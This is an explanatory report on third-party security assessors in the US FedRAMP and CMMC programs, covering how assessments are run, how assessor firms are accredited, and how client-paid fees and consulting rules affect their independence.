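# Independence and Quality of Third-Party Security Assessors in FedRAMP and CMMC

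## What do FedRAMP and CMMC assessors do?

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) are United States government programs that check the cybersecurity of private companies. FedRAMP covers cloud services, meaning storage, computing power or software that a provider runs on its own machines and customers use over a network. CMMC covers defense contractors that keep sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computers. Both programs rely on private firms to do the hands-on checking. These firms are called third-party assessment organizations (3PAOs) in FedRAMP and CMMC third-party assessment organizations (C3PAOs) in CMMC. They need accreditation or a similar approval before they can do this work, but the company under assessment hires and pays them.

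### What each program protects

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies wouldn't each have to vet the same product separately. The General Services Administration runs the program. *Cloud Security* (2024), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the program's administrators describe the approach as "do once, use many times", meaning that one assessment produces a package of security documents that other agencies can reuse. Agencies have to use FedRAMP, so a provider that passes gains access to federal customers and a listing on the FedRAMP Marketplace, where agencies look for products. Authorizations at 24 major agencies rose by about 60 percent between July 2019 and April 2023, but nine agencies told GAO that they were using cloud services without the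 required authorization.

CMMC protects two kinds of information. Federal contract information is nonpublic information that the government provides or a contractor produces under a contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as the technical drawings for a weapon part, is more sensitive, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to restrict its handling. A standard clause in defense contracts already obliges companies to protect CUI. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the final rule that established CMMC, states that the program's purpose is to verify that contractors have put the required measures in place. The program also covers subcontractors, but not purchases made up entirely of off-the-shelf commercial products. If a contract requires a CMMC level, a bidder without it cannot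 win the award.

### A FedRAMP assessment from start to finish

In the traditional route, one agency that wants the service agrees to sponsor it. FedRAMP is phasing this route out but will accept applications for it until June 11, 2027.

The provider starts by writing a system security plan, which describes the system and its boundaries and explains how the provider meets each control. A control is a security requirement, such as disabling unused accounts. FedRAMP takes its controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The provider also chooses a 3PAO. The agency can review each document when it is ready or review them all together. FedRAMP recommends reviewing them one at a time, because if the agency finds a fault late, everyone may have to redo work after the testing is over.

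Next the 3PAO writes a security assessment plan, which sets out what it will test. Its team has at least three people: a senior assessor, a junior assessor and a penetration tester, who tries to break in as an attacker would. The provider freezes development so that the system doesn't change during the assessment. According to FedRAMP's *Authorization*, the 3PAO tests the controls, validates scans for known vulnerabilities and carries out the penetration test. It then writes a security assessment report with its findings and a recommendation on certification. The provider responds with a plan of action and milestones, which lists the remaining weaknesses and when it plans to fix them.

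The agency gets the report and the provider's plan at least two weeks before a debrief meeting, where the 3PAO presents its results and the provider presents its fixes. Agency reviewers look for contradictions, such as between the network diagram and the written description, or between what the provider wrote and what the 3PAO validated. They can also send the 3PAO back to do more testing. FedRAMP says this might happen, for example, if the 3PAO never checked whether federal data was encrypted, or if it left out a component the service cannot run without. Both are significant gaps, and the agency would have to notice them by reading the report.

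If the agency's authorizing official accepts the remaining risk, they sign an authorization to operate. FedRAMP then checks that the package is complete and lists the weaknesses consistently. FedRAMP calls part of this review "cursory" and does not repeat the 3PAO's tests. Other agencies can then request the package, but each has to make its own risk decision and sign its own authorization. The provider sends monthly scan results to its agency customers, and an independent assessor returns every year.

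The agency and FedRAMP both judge the service mainly from documents. They rely largely on the 3PAO for what they know about the running system, so even a careful official would struggle to judge the service from a poor report.

### The CMMC levels and a Level 2 assessment

The government's online text of the CMMC rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (eCFR, 2024), sets out three levels, with two versions of Level 2. Pentagon program managers choose the level for each purchase based on the information involved and how much its loss would matter.

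| Level | Security requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 15 basic safeguards for federal contract information | The contractor, every year |
| Level 2 (Self) | 110 requirements for CUI, from NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor, every three years |
| Level 2 (C3PAO) | The same 110 requirements | A C3PAO |
| Level 3 | 24 further requirements, from NIST SP 800-172 | Government assessors |

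A contractor that assesses itself at Level 2 faces the same requirements and scoring as one that hires a C3PAO. It enters its own score in a Pentagon database, and a senior representative affirms compliance every year. No outsider looks at the evidence unless the Pentagon decides to check.

Level 3 is for the most critical programs. The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), the Pentagon's own team of assessors, conducts these assessments, and a contractor needs a perfect score from a C3PAO before it can apply. The extra requirements include a security operations center that runs around the clock and a penetration test at least once a year. Lower CMMC levels don't require penetration testing, so a C3PAO can send a team of just two certified assessors, one of whom leads, without the penetration tester that a 3PAO always includes.

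A Level 2 certification assessment begins, as in FedRAMP, with a system security plan. The C3PAO cannot complete the assessment without an up-to-date plan. According to Exostar, a company that sells compliance services to contractors, the C3PAO usually starts by reading the plan, policies and procedures, mostly remotely, and may then visit to interview staff and watch security measures in operation. The assessors must mark each of the 110 requirements as met, not met or not applicable. Under the eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, they may not accept drafts or unapproved policies as evidence. Each requirement has several objectives, and failing one of them normally fails the whole requirement.

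A contractor can get a "met" for a requirement it doesn't fully satisfy. A known, fixable deficiency is allowed if it arose after the security measure was in place and a documented plan shows progress on the repair. Equipment that can never comply, such as certain test instruments, is allowed if the security plan describes the exception.

The score starts at 110, and each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points depending on how much damage its absence could do. Forty-two requirements are worth five points each, so scores can be negative. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards* lists -203 as the lowest possible score and 88 as the minimum passing score. A contractor that scores 88 passes only conditionally. According to CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a copy of that part of the rule, the contractor may generally leave only one-point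 requirements open. It then has 180 days to close them, and the C3PAO must return to check them.

A contractor with a higher total can therefore get a worse result. One could score 105 and fail because it missed a single five-point requirement, while another could miss 22 one-point requirements, score 88 and pass conditionally, provided the rule allows it to postpone each one.

A certified assessor who works for the same C3PAO but was not on the assessment team reviews the work. The firm then uploads the results to a Pentagon system and issues the certificate.

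### Three ways of checking a control

NIST's assessment guides give assessors three methods: examine, interview and test. Multi-factor authentication shows how they differ. This control requires users to prove who they are in at least two ways, such as a password and a code from a phone.

To examine the control, an assessor reads the company's policy, security plan, login settings and list of accounts. In an interview, the assessor asks the administrator how new accounts are set up and which accounts, if any, are exempt. To test the control, the assessor tries to log in with only a password, from outside the network and with an administrator's account, to see whether the system refuses. Each method can miss problems. Documents can describe a rule that nobody applies, and an administrator may not know about an old account that still works with just a password. A successful test covers only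 the accounts that the assessor tried.

In CMMC, multi-factor authentication is one of two requirements with partial credit. A contractor that uses it only for remote and privileged users loses three points instead of the full five. Either deduction rules out a conditional pass.

Assessors partly choose how far to go beyond reviewing documents. FedRAMP's *3PAO Obligations and Performance Guide*, a training course, tells them to assess controls through "observation, interviews, and/or manual testing", which gives them wide discretion over which methods to use. The new rules in FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) allow less discretion. Assessors must confirm both that the provider did what it documented and that the measure has the intended effect. They must examine the measure itself, including the underlying code where appropriate, not just documents or screenshots.

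### Sampling and system boundaries

Assessors often cannot check every laptop, account or server, so they check a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. Suppose a contractor has 3,000 laptops and 60 of them, or 2 percent, lack the required encryption. An assessor who picks 30 at random has about a 55 percent chance (0.98 to the 30th power) of finding no faulty laptops. The result is even less reliable if the contractor picks the 30. FedRAMP's current guidance lists automated checks of a complete population among the evidence assessors should use, and reserves representative sampling for cases where a full review is impossible or would add little.

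Assessors sample from the systems inside the assessment's boundary. The choice of boundary may matter more than any single test, because assessors don't look for weaknesses outside it.

A CMMC assessment covers equipment that can process, store or transmit CUI and equipment that provides security for it. It excludes machines that the contractor has physically or logically separated from CUI. A large manufacturer can therefore keep its CUI on a small, separate network and have only that network assessed, so the certificate is not evidence about the rest of the company. The contractor draws up the inventory. According to Etactics, another compliance vendor, the lead assessor verifies it against network diagrams, the security plan, policies and organization charts. Those are mostly the contractor's own documents, so an assessor who checked nothing else could miss a server that the contractor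 had forgotten.

The tested boundary in FedRAMP can also exclude services that are essential to the product. The debrief with the agency covers these services, and the agency has to explicitly accept the risk they pose.

The two programs also overlap when a contractor assesses itself at Level 2. The contractor may keep CUI in an outside cloud service if the service has FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate level or higher, or meets equivalent requirements. The contractor's security then depends partly on a 3PAO's earlier assessment of that service.

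### Who decides

On the traditional route, a 3PAO recommends whether to authorize a service, but a government authorizing official makes the decision. The official can turn down a service that the 3PAO favored, demand more tests, or accept a risk that the 3PAO reported.

A C3PAO's assessment determines whether a company receives CMMC Level 2 certification. The eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* makes these firms responsible for conducting Level 2 certification assessments and issuing certificates "based on the results". Under the section on certification, a company that earns a passing score receives final status. No Pentagon official has to approve the certificate first. The Pentagon still decides who wins the contract, but it accepts the C3PAO's result on certification.

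A contractor that believes it failed a CMMC assessment unfairly can appeal to the C3PAO, and either of them can then take the dispute to the Cyber AB, the private nonprofit that authorizes C3PAOs, for a final ruling. An undeserved pass would probably go unappealed, because only the contractor and the C3PAO have the right to appeal. However, if someone questions a certification, the Pentagon's CMMC office can order a government assessment by DIBCAC, and that result overrides the C3PAO's. By then, the contractor may already hold the contract and the data.

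FedRAMP, meanwhile, has been narrowing its assessors' role further. Its newer route, Program Certification, has no sponsoring agency, and FedRAMP makes the certification decision itself. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, a page for assessors, says that assessors on this route no longer make an overall recommendation or write a separate report. They give their findings to the provider, which puts them in its own security record, and they must check that the provider has not improperly altered the findings. FedRAMP now calls the firms "independent assessment services". FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* attributes the change to the law that established the program in statute. Under that law, FedRAMP itself does the assessing and may use outside firms to analyze and vouch for a provider's materials.

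### Where the programs stand in late 2026

FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules for 2026 took effect on July 4. FedRAMP now uses "certification" instead of "authorization" because many people had taken the old word to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk, according to the cloud-provider version of its *What's Changing in 2026*. Classes B, C and D roughly match the old Low, Moderate and High levels, and FedRAMP (2026) describes Class A as a new entry tier. In November, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that a product from the AI company Perplexity was the first to earn a Class C certification fully under the new rules and FedRAMP 20x, the faster process replacing the traditional one.

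CMMC began on November 10, 2025 with a phase that relied mainly on self-assessment. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, the Pentagon suspended the next phase on July 13, 2026. That phase would have introduced the general requirement for C3PAO certification in November 2026. Contractors must still assess themselves, and the government conducts selected assessments of its own.

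## How does a firm become an accredited assessor?

The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a private nonprofit, examines a firm that wants to become a FedRAMP assessor, and FedRAMP then decides whether to recognize it. For CMMC, the Cyber AB approves the firm, but two Pentagon offices have to clear it first.

FedRAMP and CMMC both use the international standard ISO/IEC 17020. According to European Accreditation, an association of accreditation bodies, the standard sets requirements for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of inspection bodies. Firms that inspect food or buildings also use it, so each program adds its own requirements.

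### The law behind FedRAMP's assessors

FedRAMP relied on private assessors for more than a decade before any statute covered them. According to FedRAMP, the 2011 memo that created the program required it to set up a system of third-party assessments. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022. Section 3611 of title 44 of the U.S. Code lets the head of the General Services Administration decide whether FedRAMP may use an "independent assessment service." The section sets no qualifications for these firms, so the requirements for A2LA accreditation and ISO compliance come from FedRAMP's own rules.

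Section 3612 requires assessors to report any foreign interest, influence or control every year, and any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours. Section 3613 requires agencies to presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate, so a 3PAO's work carries some legal weight even with agencies that didn't hire the firm. An agency can still demand more security if it can show a need. If it finds the materials wholly or substantially deficient, it has to record its reasons in the package.

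These sections expire on December 23, 2027, unless Congress renews them. Expiry wouldn't necessarily end private assessment, since FedRAMP used assessors before the law existed and its own rules now repeat the duty to report foreign ties. But the presumption of adequacy and the permission in section 3611 would lose their basis in statute.

### A2LA's examination of the firm

A2LA was founded in 1978 and is the only accreditor that FedRAMP uses, according to *Accreditation Advances Public Safety Cybersecurity* (Kamauf, 2025), an article by an A2LA employee. A2LA also runs programs in many other fields, including forensic examination, construction materials and cannabis testing.

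Before a firm can apply to become a 3PAO, it must hold accreditation in A2LA's general program for cybersecurity inspection bodies for at least a year. When A2LA (2018) announced this waiting period, it explained that the firm's management system needs time to mature and that the firm should show experience in a similar scheme before it takes on FedRAMP work.

A2LA then assesses the technical competence of the firm's staff and checks the firm against ISO/IEC 17020 and R311. R311 is a set of FedRAMP-specific requirements that A2LA publishes and enforces and that FedRAMP helps revise. It covers the roles each assessment team needs, the qualifications for each role, and training. A revision described in FedRAMP's *A2LA Updates the R311* (2023) added a form for declaring foreign ownership, control or influence. It also put two feedback forms online to make them easier for cloud providers and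 3PAOs to complete.

### Staff qualifications and tests

FedRAMP and A2LA worked out changes to the staffing rules after a strategy session with 3PAOs in fiscal year 2024. At the session, FedRAMP complained that 3PAOs kept submitting work that fell short on documentation and on the accuracy and completeness of testing, which forced repeated resubmissions. The 3PAOs complained that training junior staff cost too much.

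The changes that FedRAMP then put out for comment would set these requirements for each role:

| Role | Experience | Certifications |
|---|---|---|
| Senior assessor | Five years of auditing or assessment | Two, at least one from a list of more advanced certifications |
| Penetration tester | Two years of penetration testing | One from a list of relevant certifications |
| Junior assessor | None specified | None (the old rules required certification) |

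The senior assessor is responsible for the quality of the whole team's work and signs off on it. Under the proposal, a firm could hire junior assessors without certifications and put them on assessments immediately, under a senior assessor's supervision. Annual training would fall from 32 hours to 24, but the firm would have to spend at least six hours on each of four subjects where FedRAMP often found mistakes: system boundaries and diagrams, encryption, the interpretation of NIST controls, and multi-factor authentication.

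This would make training cheaper and better targeted, but it's less clear that it would resolve FedRAMP's complaint about quality. That would depend largely on how closely senior assessors supervised uncertified colleagues, and closer supervision also costs money. FedRAMP's 2026 rules don't settle the matter, because they list no qualifications and instead require firms to follow the latest version of R311.

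Assessors must also pass a practical test. A2LA uses a single company, BCR Cyber (formerly the Baltimore Cyber Range), for this test. A team has four hours to read a shortened system security plan and check 20 controls for compliance in a simulated cloud environment, using the same three methods as in a real assessment.

Because BCR Cyber runs the exercise's simulated system, it can know which faults are there and compare them with what the team found. This is an advantage over assessments of real cloud services, where nobody has a complete list of the faults. But the simulation is small, and no paying client is waiting for a good result.

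At the time of the proposal, only senior and junior assessors had to take this test. FedRAMP wanted to add an individual exam for penetration testers, with a multiple-choice paper and a practical test on a live network of Windows and Linux machines. The tester would have to find faults in the network and match them to five NIST controls.

On top of this, FedRAMP lists eight required training courses for 3PAOs. The first, on their obligations and performance, takes 41 minutes.

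### FedRAMP's decision and renewal

A favorable assessment from A2LA is only a recommendation, which FedRAMP reviews before making its own decision. Approved firms are listed on the FedRAMP Marketplace and can assess services for Class B, C and D certifications. FedRAMP's rules also bar it from accepting attestations from any assessor it hasn't recognized (FedRAMP, 2026).

To keep its recognition, the firm needs a favorable A2LA review every year and a full on-site reassessment every two years. If A2LA finds a problem, the firm has 75 days to correct it. If the problem remains after that, A2LA reports the firm's status to FedRAMP, the firm's Marketplace listing changes to "In Remediation", and the firm must give FedRAMP a plan to fix it. If the accreditation lapses, FedRAMP removes the firm's recognition as soon as A2LA notifies it.

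FedRAMP also requires firms to deliver complete and clear documents on time, test accurately, resist pressure from the provider and keep evidence intact. It treats any work by unqualified staff as invalid. A firm that has advised a provider on a service must generally wait two years before assessing that service.

The Consolidated Rules for 2026 reformatted most of these requirements without changing them much. FedRAMP identifies one significant change, a rule titled "Actually Do Assessments", which requires a firm to complete at least two assessments every two years. A firm that does only two will get little practice. But under the old rules, a firm could apparently stay on the list without assessing anyone, which left FedRAMP with no recent work to judge it by.

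### The 12 requirements for a C3PAO

In November 2020 the Pentagon signed a no-cost contract with a new nonprofit, the CMMC Accreditation Body, to approve CMMC assessors. The nonprofit renamed itself the Cyber AB in 2022, and its contract can run for up to ten and a half years. The eCFR's *Accreditation Body*, the section of the CMMC rule on the Cyber AB's duties, allows only one such body at a time. The Pentagon's CMMC office must approve the requirements that the Cyber AB proposes for C3PAOs.

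The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) lists 12 requirements that a candidate firm had to meet and reports that officials had not enforced all of them.

| Requirement | Who verifies it |
|---|---|
| Submit an application | Cyber AB |
| Pay an application fee | Cyber AB |
| Pass a background check on the business | Cyber AB |
| Pass a review of foreign ownership, control or influence | Cyber AB |
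| Attend an interview about operations and readiness | Cyber AB |
| Sign a C3PAO agreement and code of conduct | Cyber AB |
| Pay an activation fee | Cyber AB |
| Show proof of insurance | Cyber AB |
| Set up an appeals process | Cyber AB |
| Employ or contract a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead | Cyber AB |
| Pass a second background check | The Pentagon's CMMC office |
| Pass a CMMC Level 2 assessment | DIBCAC |

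The Cyber AB runs a background check on the company, drawing on a business credit report, to find out whether Americans own it, whether it can pay its debts, and whether anyone has taken legal action against it. The CMMC office's background check covers people connected with the company. An outside firm uses AI to search watchlists, news reports and other sources for links to foreign adversaries, financial crime or cybersecurity fraud.

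Most of the 12 requirements concern the firm's paperwork, finances and ownership. Only the requirements for certified staff and a DIBCAC assessment directly concern technical skill, and the DIBCAC assessment covers the firm's own computers, not its work for clients.

The final CMMC rule, which took effect in December 2024, changed some of these requirements. A certified assessor now does the firm's quality reviews, so the firm no longer needs a certified quality control lead. The government also plays a larger role in reviewing foreign ties. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency assesses the risk, and the CMMC office decides whether the firm is eligible. A firm whose foreign ties change has 15 business days to report the change, compared with 48 hours in FedRAMP.

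The rule also requires everyone at the firm who takes part in assessments to go through a Tier 3 background investigation, a government check used to decide whether a person is eligible for sensitive national security work. Passing it doesn't give them a security clearance. People who can't get a Tier 3 investigation must meet an equivalent standard that the Pentagon sets.

### How individual assessors qualify

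CMMC certifies individual assessors separately from the firms that employ them. A candidate first trains as a CMMC certified professional and passes an exam on the program. Certified professionals can join an assessment team only under the supervision of a CMMC certified assessor, who is responsible for the team's findings. Certified assessor is the next grade up and requires more training and exams.

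At the time of the inspector general's audit, a subsidiary of the Cyber AB ran this system of training and exams, so the Cyber AB both approved the firms and owned the body that certified their staff. In December 2025, ISACA, a professional association whose members include IT auditors, announced that it would take over certifying individuals. The Cyber AB kept its role as the program's accreditation body. The CMMC rule also requires it to ensure that the certifying organization complies with ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people.

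### DIBCAC's assessment of the firm

DIBCAC puts each candidate firm through the same kind of assessment that the firm will later perform at defense contractors.

A candidate C3PAO fails if it misses a single requirement, though it can appeal. A contractor, by contrast, can pass conditionally with a score of 88. A candidate that passes is cleared to continue toward authorization but doesn't receive a CMMC certificate.

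The firm's own security is worth checking because a C3PAO keeps its clients' assessment records for six years, and an attacker could use those records to find a contractor's weaknesses. But a firm can run a secure network without being good at finding faults in someone else's, and the check may be an especially poor test of that skill for small firms. One candidate in the inspector general's audit had only two employees, so it had very few accounts and devices to protect. Passing would be weak evidence that they could assess a manufacturer with thousands of machines.

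Once a firm has met all the requirements, the Cyber AB authorizes it to assess contractors and issue certificates. The Cyber AB had authorized 48 firms by September 2023. In November 2024, the CMMC office told the auditors that all the firms would need to go through authorization again before assessing anyone under the final rule.

DIBCAC repeats its assessment every three years. The Pentagon told the inspector general that reauthorization follows the same process as the original authorization, and agreed to have the Cyber AB set out how it tracks this.

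### Who checks the accreditors

Another international standard, ISO/IEC 17011, covers the organizations that accredit others. It requires them to have accreditation policies and a process for evaluating and monitoring the staff who carry out accreditation. *International Recognition*, a page by ANAB, an American accreditation body, explains that accreditors show compliance through peer assessment, in which accreditors from other organizations examine their work.

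A2LA has long experience with ISO/IEC 17011. NIST (2025) lists recognitions under the standard going back to 2007, but they are for telecommunications programs, not FedRAMP. FedRAMP's recognition rules set duties for FedRAMP and the assessors but none for A2LA.

The CMMC rule demands more of the accreditor. The Cyber AB's directors and professional staff need Tier 3 investigations. The Cyber AB itself must undergo a review of its foreign ties and pass a DIBCAC assessment of its security every three years. It must also comply fully with ISO/IEC 17011 and complete a peer assessment within 24 months of "DoD approval". The inspector general counted those 24 months from the date the CMMC rule took effect, which puts the deadline in December 2026 at the earliest.

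The Cyber AB doesn't appear to have announced that it has met the standard. In May 2026 its *CMMC Accreditation* page still described it as pursuing recognition, and said it would begin accrediting C3PAOs once it succeeded. Until then it can only authorize them. An authorized C3PAO does the same assessments and issues the same certificates as an accredited one, so the difference is hard for a defense contractor to see.

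One sign of movement is that Redspin (2026) announced on November 10, 2026, that it had achieved ISO/IEC 17020 accreditation and was one of the first accredited C3PAOs. If the Cyber AB granted that accreditation, it has probably also met the standard it must meet itself. But other bodies, including ANAB, also accredit firms to ISO/IEC 17020. ANAB's *Calendar of Events* (2026) lists a three-hour session at the Cyber AB's conference on what to expect from an ISO/IEC 17020 assessment. Redspin's announcement therefore doesn't settle whether the Cyber AB has met its standard.

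C3PAOs also have a deadline to comply with ISO/IEC 17020, but the rule and the Cyber AB count it from different dates. The rule, as published in the eCFR, gives each firm 27 months from its own authorization, so a firm that the Cyber AB authorized in January 2025 would have until April 2027. The FAQ on the Cyber AB's website counts the 27 months from when the Cyber AB completes its own ISO/IEC 17011 accreditation. If that happened in December 2026, the same firm would have until March 2029. The rule is binding, so a firm that relied on the website could miss its deadline by almost two years.

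ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) announced the first new editions of both standards since 2012. A2LA's requirements for 3PAOs already list both the old and new editions of ISO/IEC 17020. As of July 2026, the CMMC rule still names the 2012 edition. The rule also requires the Cyber AB to belong to two international accreditation bodies, but according to SAC, Singapore's accreditation body, a single new organization took over their work on January 1, 2026. The Pentagon will probably have to update the rule or explain how it applies.

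### The two chains compared

| | FedRAMP (3PAO) | CMMC (C3PAO) |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the firm | A2LA | Cyber AB, the CMMC office and DIBCAC |
| Who makes the final decision | FedRAMP | Cyber AB |
| Experience before approval | At least one year in A2LA's cybersecurity program | No similar waiting period among the 12 requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Before recognition | Within 27 months after authorization |
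| Practical test of assessors | Team exercise in a simulated cloud | Training and exams for individuals |
| Government test of the firm's own security | Not among the recognition rules | DIBCAC assessment against 110 requirements |
| Regular review | A2LA review every year, full reassessment every two | DIBCAC assessment every three years |
| Minimum workload | Two assessments every two years | None in the rule's list of duties |

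FedRAMP tests more directly than CMMC whether a firm's team can find faults, and it reviews the firm more often. CMMC examines the firm's own security and the backgrounds of its staff more closely. It also lets firms begin work before they have met the ISO standard, which FedRAMP does not allow.

### What the ISO standards leave untested

An accreditor working to ISO/IEC 17020 checks whether a firm has competent staff, follows consistent procedures and protects its impartiality. These qualities make good assessments more likely, but they don't show that any particular assessment was right.

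Suppose an assessor tests multi-factor authentication on a sample of accounts and misses an old account that still needs only a password. The assessor has the right certifications, chose the sample by the firm's usual method and recorded every step, and a colleague reviewed the file. An accreditor reviewing the assessment could conclude that the firm had done everything the standard requires. The assessor's finding would still be wrong, and the accreditor could discover this only by testing more accounts on the company's system.

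FedRAMP's experience suggests that this is a practical problem. In fiscal year 2024, it complained that some 3PAOs' testing was still inaccurate and incomplete, though all of them needed A2LA accreditation to do the work. Accredited firms can therefore turn in poor assessments, and someone has to review their work critically afterward. FedRAMP didn't say how common the failures were, so its complaint can't show how much accreditation helps.

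ISO/IEC 17011 covers how the accreditor runs its own operation, so it bears even less directly on the security of a contractor's computers. The Pentagon's chief information officer (CIO) nevertheless planned to rely on it as assurance that the approval process for C3PAOs works. In response to the audit, the CIO's office pointed out that the standard covers quality assurance and requires peer review, and that its staff were in regular contact with the Cyber AB. The inspector general accepted that the standard helps but didn't think it was enough. The Cyber AB's compliance with the standard can't show that the CMMC office did its background checks properly or that DIBCAC assessed a candidate correctly. The Cyber AB was also already authorizing firms while it worked toward the standard.

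## Who pays the assessors, and does that bias their findings?

In both programs, the company being assessed chooses the assessor, agrees on a fee with it and can hire a different firm next time. An assessor who writes a harsh report therefore risks losing a customer. FedRAMP and CMMC both have conflict-of-interest rules, but these mainly cover consulting and ownership, and they still let the company choose and pay its assessor. The clearest evidence of how this arrangement can affect findings comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured how the findings differed.

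### Who hires the assessor

In a 2012 FAQ, FedRAMP described choosing and paying a 3PAO as a contractual matter between the cloud provider and the agency, and said that agencies typically make the provider pay. It considered the 3PAO's independence "assured" by the requirements of ISO/IEC 17020.

The part of the CMMC rule that CustomsMobile reproduces requires a contractor to obtain its own assessment from a C3PAO. Contractors also choose the firm, according to *What is a C3PAO and What Do They Do?*, a guide by the vendor ISI Defense.

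FedRAMP assessments happen every year, so keeping a provider as a client is worth far more to an assessor than a single fee. CMMC assessors wait three years for the next fee. Providers sometimes change firms. The news organization ProPublica reports that Kratos replaced Coalfire, another 3PAO, as the assessor of Microsoft's GCC High. Providers can switch for ordinary reasons, such as price or scheduling, so it is hard for an outsider to tell when one is looking for a more lenient report.

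FedRAMP's minimum workload may add a little to the pressure to retain clients, because a 3PAO that does only two assessments in two years needs both to keep its recognition.

### What it costs

Government data on assessment prices is limited. GAO asked six agencies and 13 cloud providers what they had spent pursuing FedRAMP authorizations, and their estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. The estimates varied partly because the agencies and providers counted costs differently, as the Office of Management and Budget had never told them which costs to track. The estimates also cover the whole authorization, of which the 3PAO's fee is only one part.

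The FedRAMP Marketplace won't provide better data on fees. *FedRAMP Compliance 2026*, an article by the consultancy Elevate Consult, reports that FedRAMP dropped a planned requirement on pricing information and will not request, store or publish assessors' prices. Outsiders therefore lack a useful warning sign, since a firm that charges less than thorough testing would cost probably isn't testing thoroughly.

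Assessors pay fees too. A2LA quotes each firm individually for accreditation, and a C3PAO pays the Cyber AB an application fee and later an activation fee. The Cyber AB works for the Pentagon without pay, so it needs other income. eCFR's *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body* requires it to show the CMMC office all its plans for potential revenue, including fees, licensing, memberships and partnerships.

The accreditors therefore have a similar conflict of interest, since they earn money from firms they may have to turn away. Theirs is probably milder. A defense contractor can choose among many C3PAOs, but C3PAOs can only use the Cyber AB and 3PAOs can only use A2LA, so neither can threaten to switch to an easier accreditor. An accreditor would still lose income if it removed many firms.

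### The rules on consulting

A firm that advises on a cloud service must wait two years before assessing it under FedRAMP, with exceptions only for pilots and similar projects. If a firm breaks this rule, FedRAMP may call it to a meeting, demand a corrective action plan or revoke its recognition.

The bar applies only to the service the 3PAO advised on. If a provider sells an email service and a storage service, a 3PAO could advise on the email service for a large fee and assess the storage service in the same month without breaking this particular rule. The consulting fee would still give it a reason to keep the provider happy.

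CMMC bars anyone who has worked as a consultant to prepare an organization for any CMMC assessment from taking part in that organization's Level 2 certification assessment for three years. The bar applies to the whole organization and covers both firms and individuals. eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* requires C3PAOs to keep records of the organizations they have consulted for. C3PAOs must also avoid conflicts of interest, including apparent ones, and disclose any actual or potential conflict to the Cyber AB in writing. The Cyber AB's own directors and employees disclose theirs to the CMMC office, and they can't take part in CMMC work for a year after leaving.

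Both programs let the same firm consult and assess. 3PAOs can work as assessors or advisers, according to *FedRAMP 3PAOs*, an article by the audit firm Linford & Co. C3PAOs can also sell consulting and mock assessments. Under the rule in the eCFR, the certified professionals who join CMMC assessment teams also train to advise contractors, so one person could help one contractor prepare and later help assess another.

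Both bars also cover only past consulting. An assessor may hope to sell the client consulting work after the assessment, and a favorable report might help win it. In FedRAMP, the firm then couldn't assess that service for two years, but it might accept this if the consulting paid better. CMMC's three-year bar doesn't cover a firm that negotiates such a deal in the middle of an assessment, though the program's general duty to avoid conflicts might.

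### Advice during an assessment

During an assessment, FedRAMP lets assessors suggest ways to improve the provider's security or make its reporting clearer, unless this is likely to compromise the assessment's objectivity. A matching rule lets the provider ask for such advice. Under FedRAMP's guidance, an assessor can't tell the provider "if you implement it like this then you will pass".

FedRAMP states on another guidance page that "collaboration does not weaken independence", as long as assessors keep enough distance to challenge the provider's claims. An assessor who finds a dangerous fault and knows how to fix it should be able to tell the provider how. But if the provider takes the advice, the assessor may end up judging their own idea. FedRAMP presumably doesn't count such advice as consulting, because an assessor who gave it couldn't then do the next annual assessment.

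The assessor's findings reach FedRAMP through the provider, which puts them in its own records. FedRAMP requires the assessor's overall summary to include any failures and disputes, and the assessor must check that the provider hasn't altered the summary inappropriately. These requirements protect the findings an assessor reports, but not any it leaves out to keep the client.

CMMC may ease the tension differently. According to Elevate Consult, a contractor whose certification assessment is going badly can convert it into a mock assessment, in which case the C3PAO can report only which requirements the contractor met and cannot advise on repairs. If so, a C3PAO could be frank about failures with less risk of angering the client. But the Pentagon might never learn how many contractors converted their assessments because they were about to fail.

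### Impartiality under ISO/IEC 17020

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies into three types, which the checklists by GoAudits, *ISO 17020:2012 Checklist*, and PJLA, *LF 56 Inspection*, set out:

| Type | What it is | Whom it inspects for |
|---|---|---|
| A | An outside (third-party) inspection body | Outside parties |
| B | A separate unit of an organization that designs, makes or uses the items it inspects | Its parent organization only |
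| C | An identifiable but not necessarily separate part of such an organization | Its parent, other parties or both |

In 2012 FedRAMP accepted Types A and C under an earlier edition of ISO/IEC 17020, though a cloud provider could not itself be a 3PAO. The March 2026 edition replaces Types B and C with a single "Type non-A" (ISO, 2026). Accredited firms have three years to move to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*.

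NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide by an Australian accreditor, lists the conditions for Type A in the new edition. The firm and its staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect or similar competing items. The firm also may not belong to a company that does any of these things, or share with such a company any owners, board appointees or managers who could influence an inspection. Under ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), guidance from the international association of accreditors on the older edition, a firm that breaks the conditions on its own activities or its parent company can't make up for it with extra precautions.

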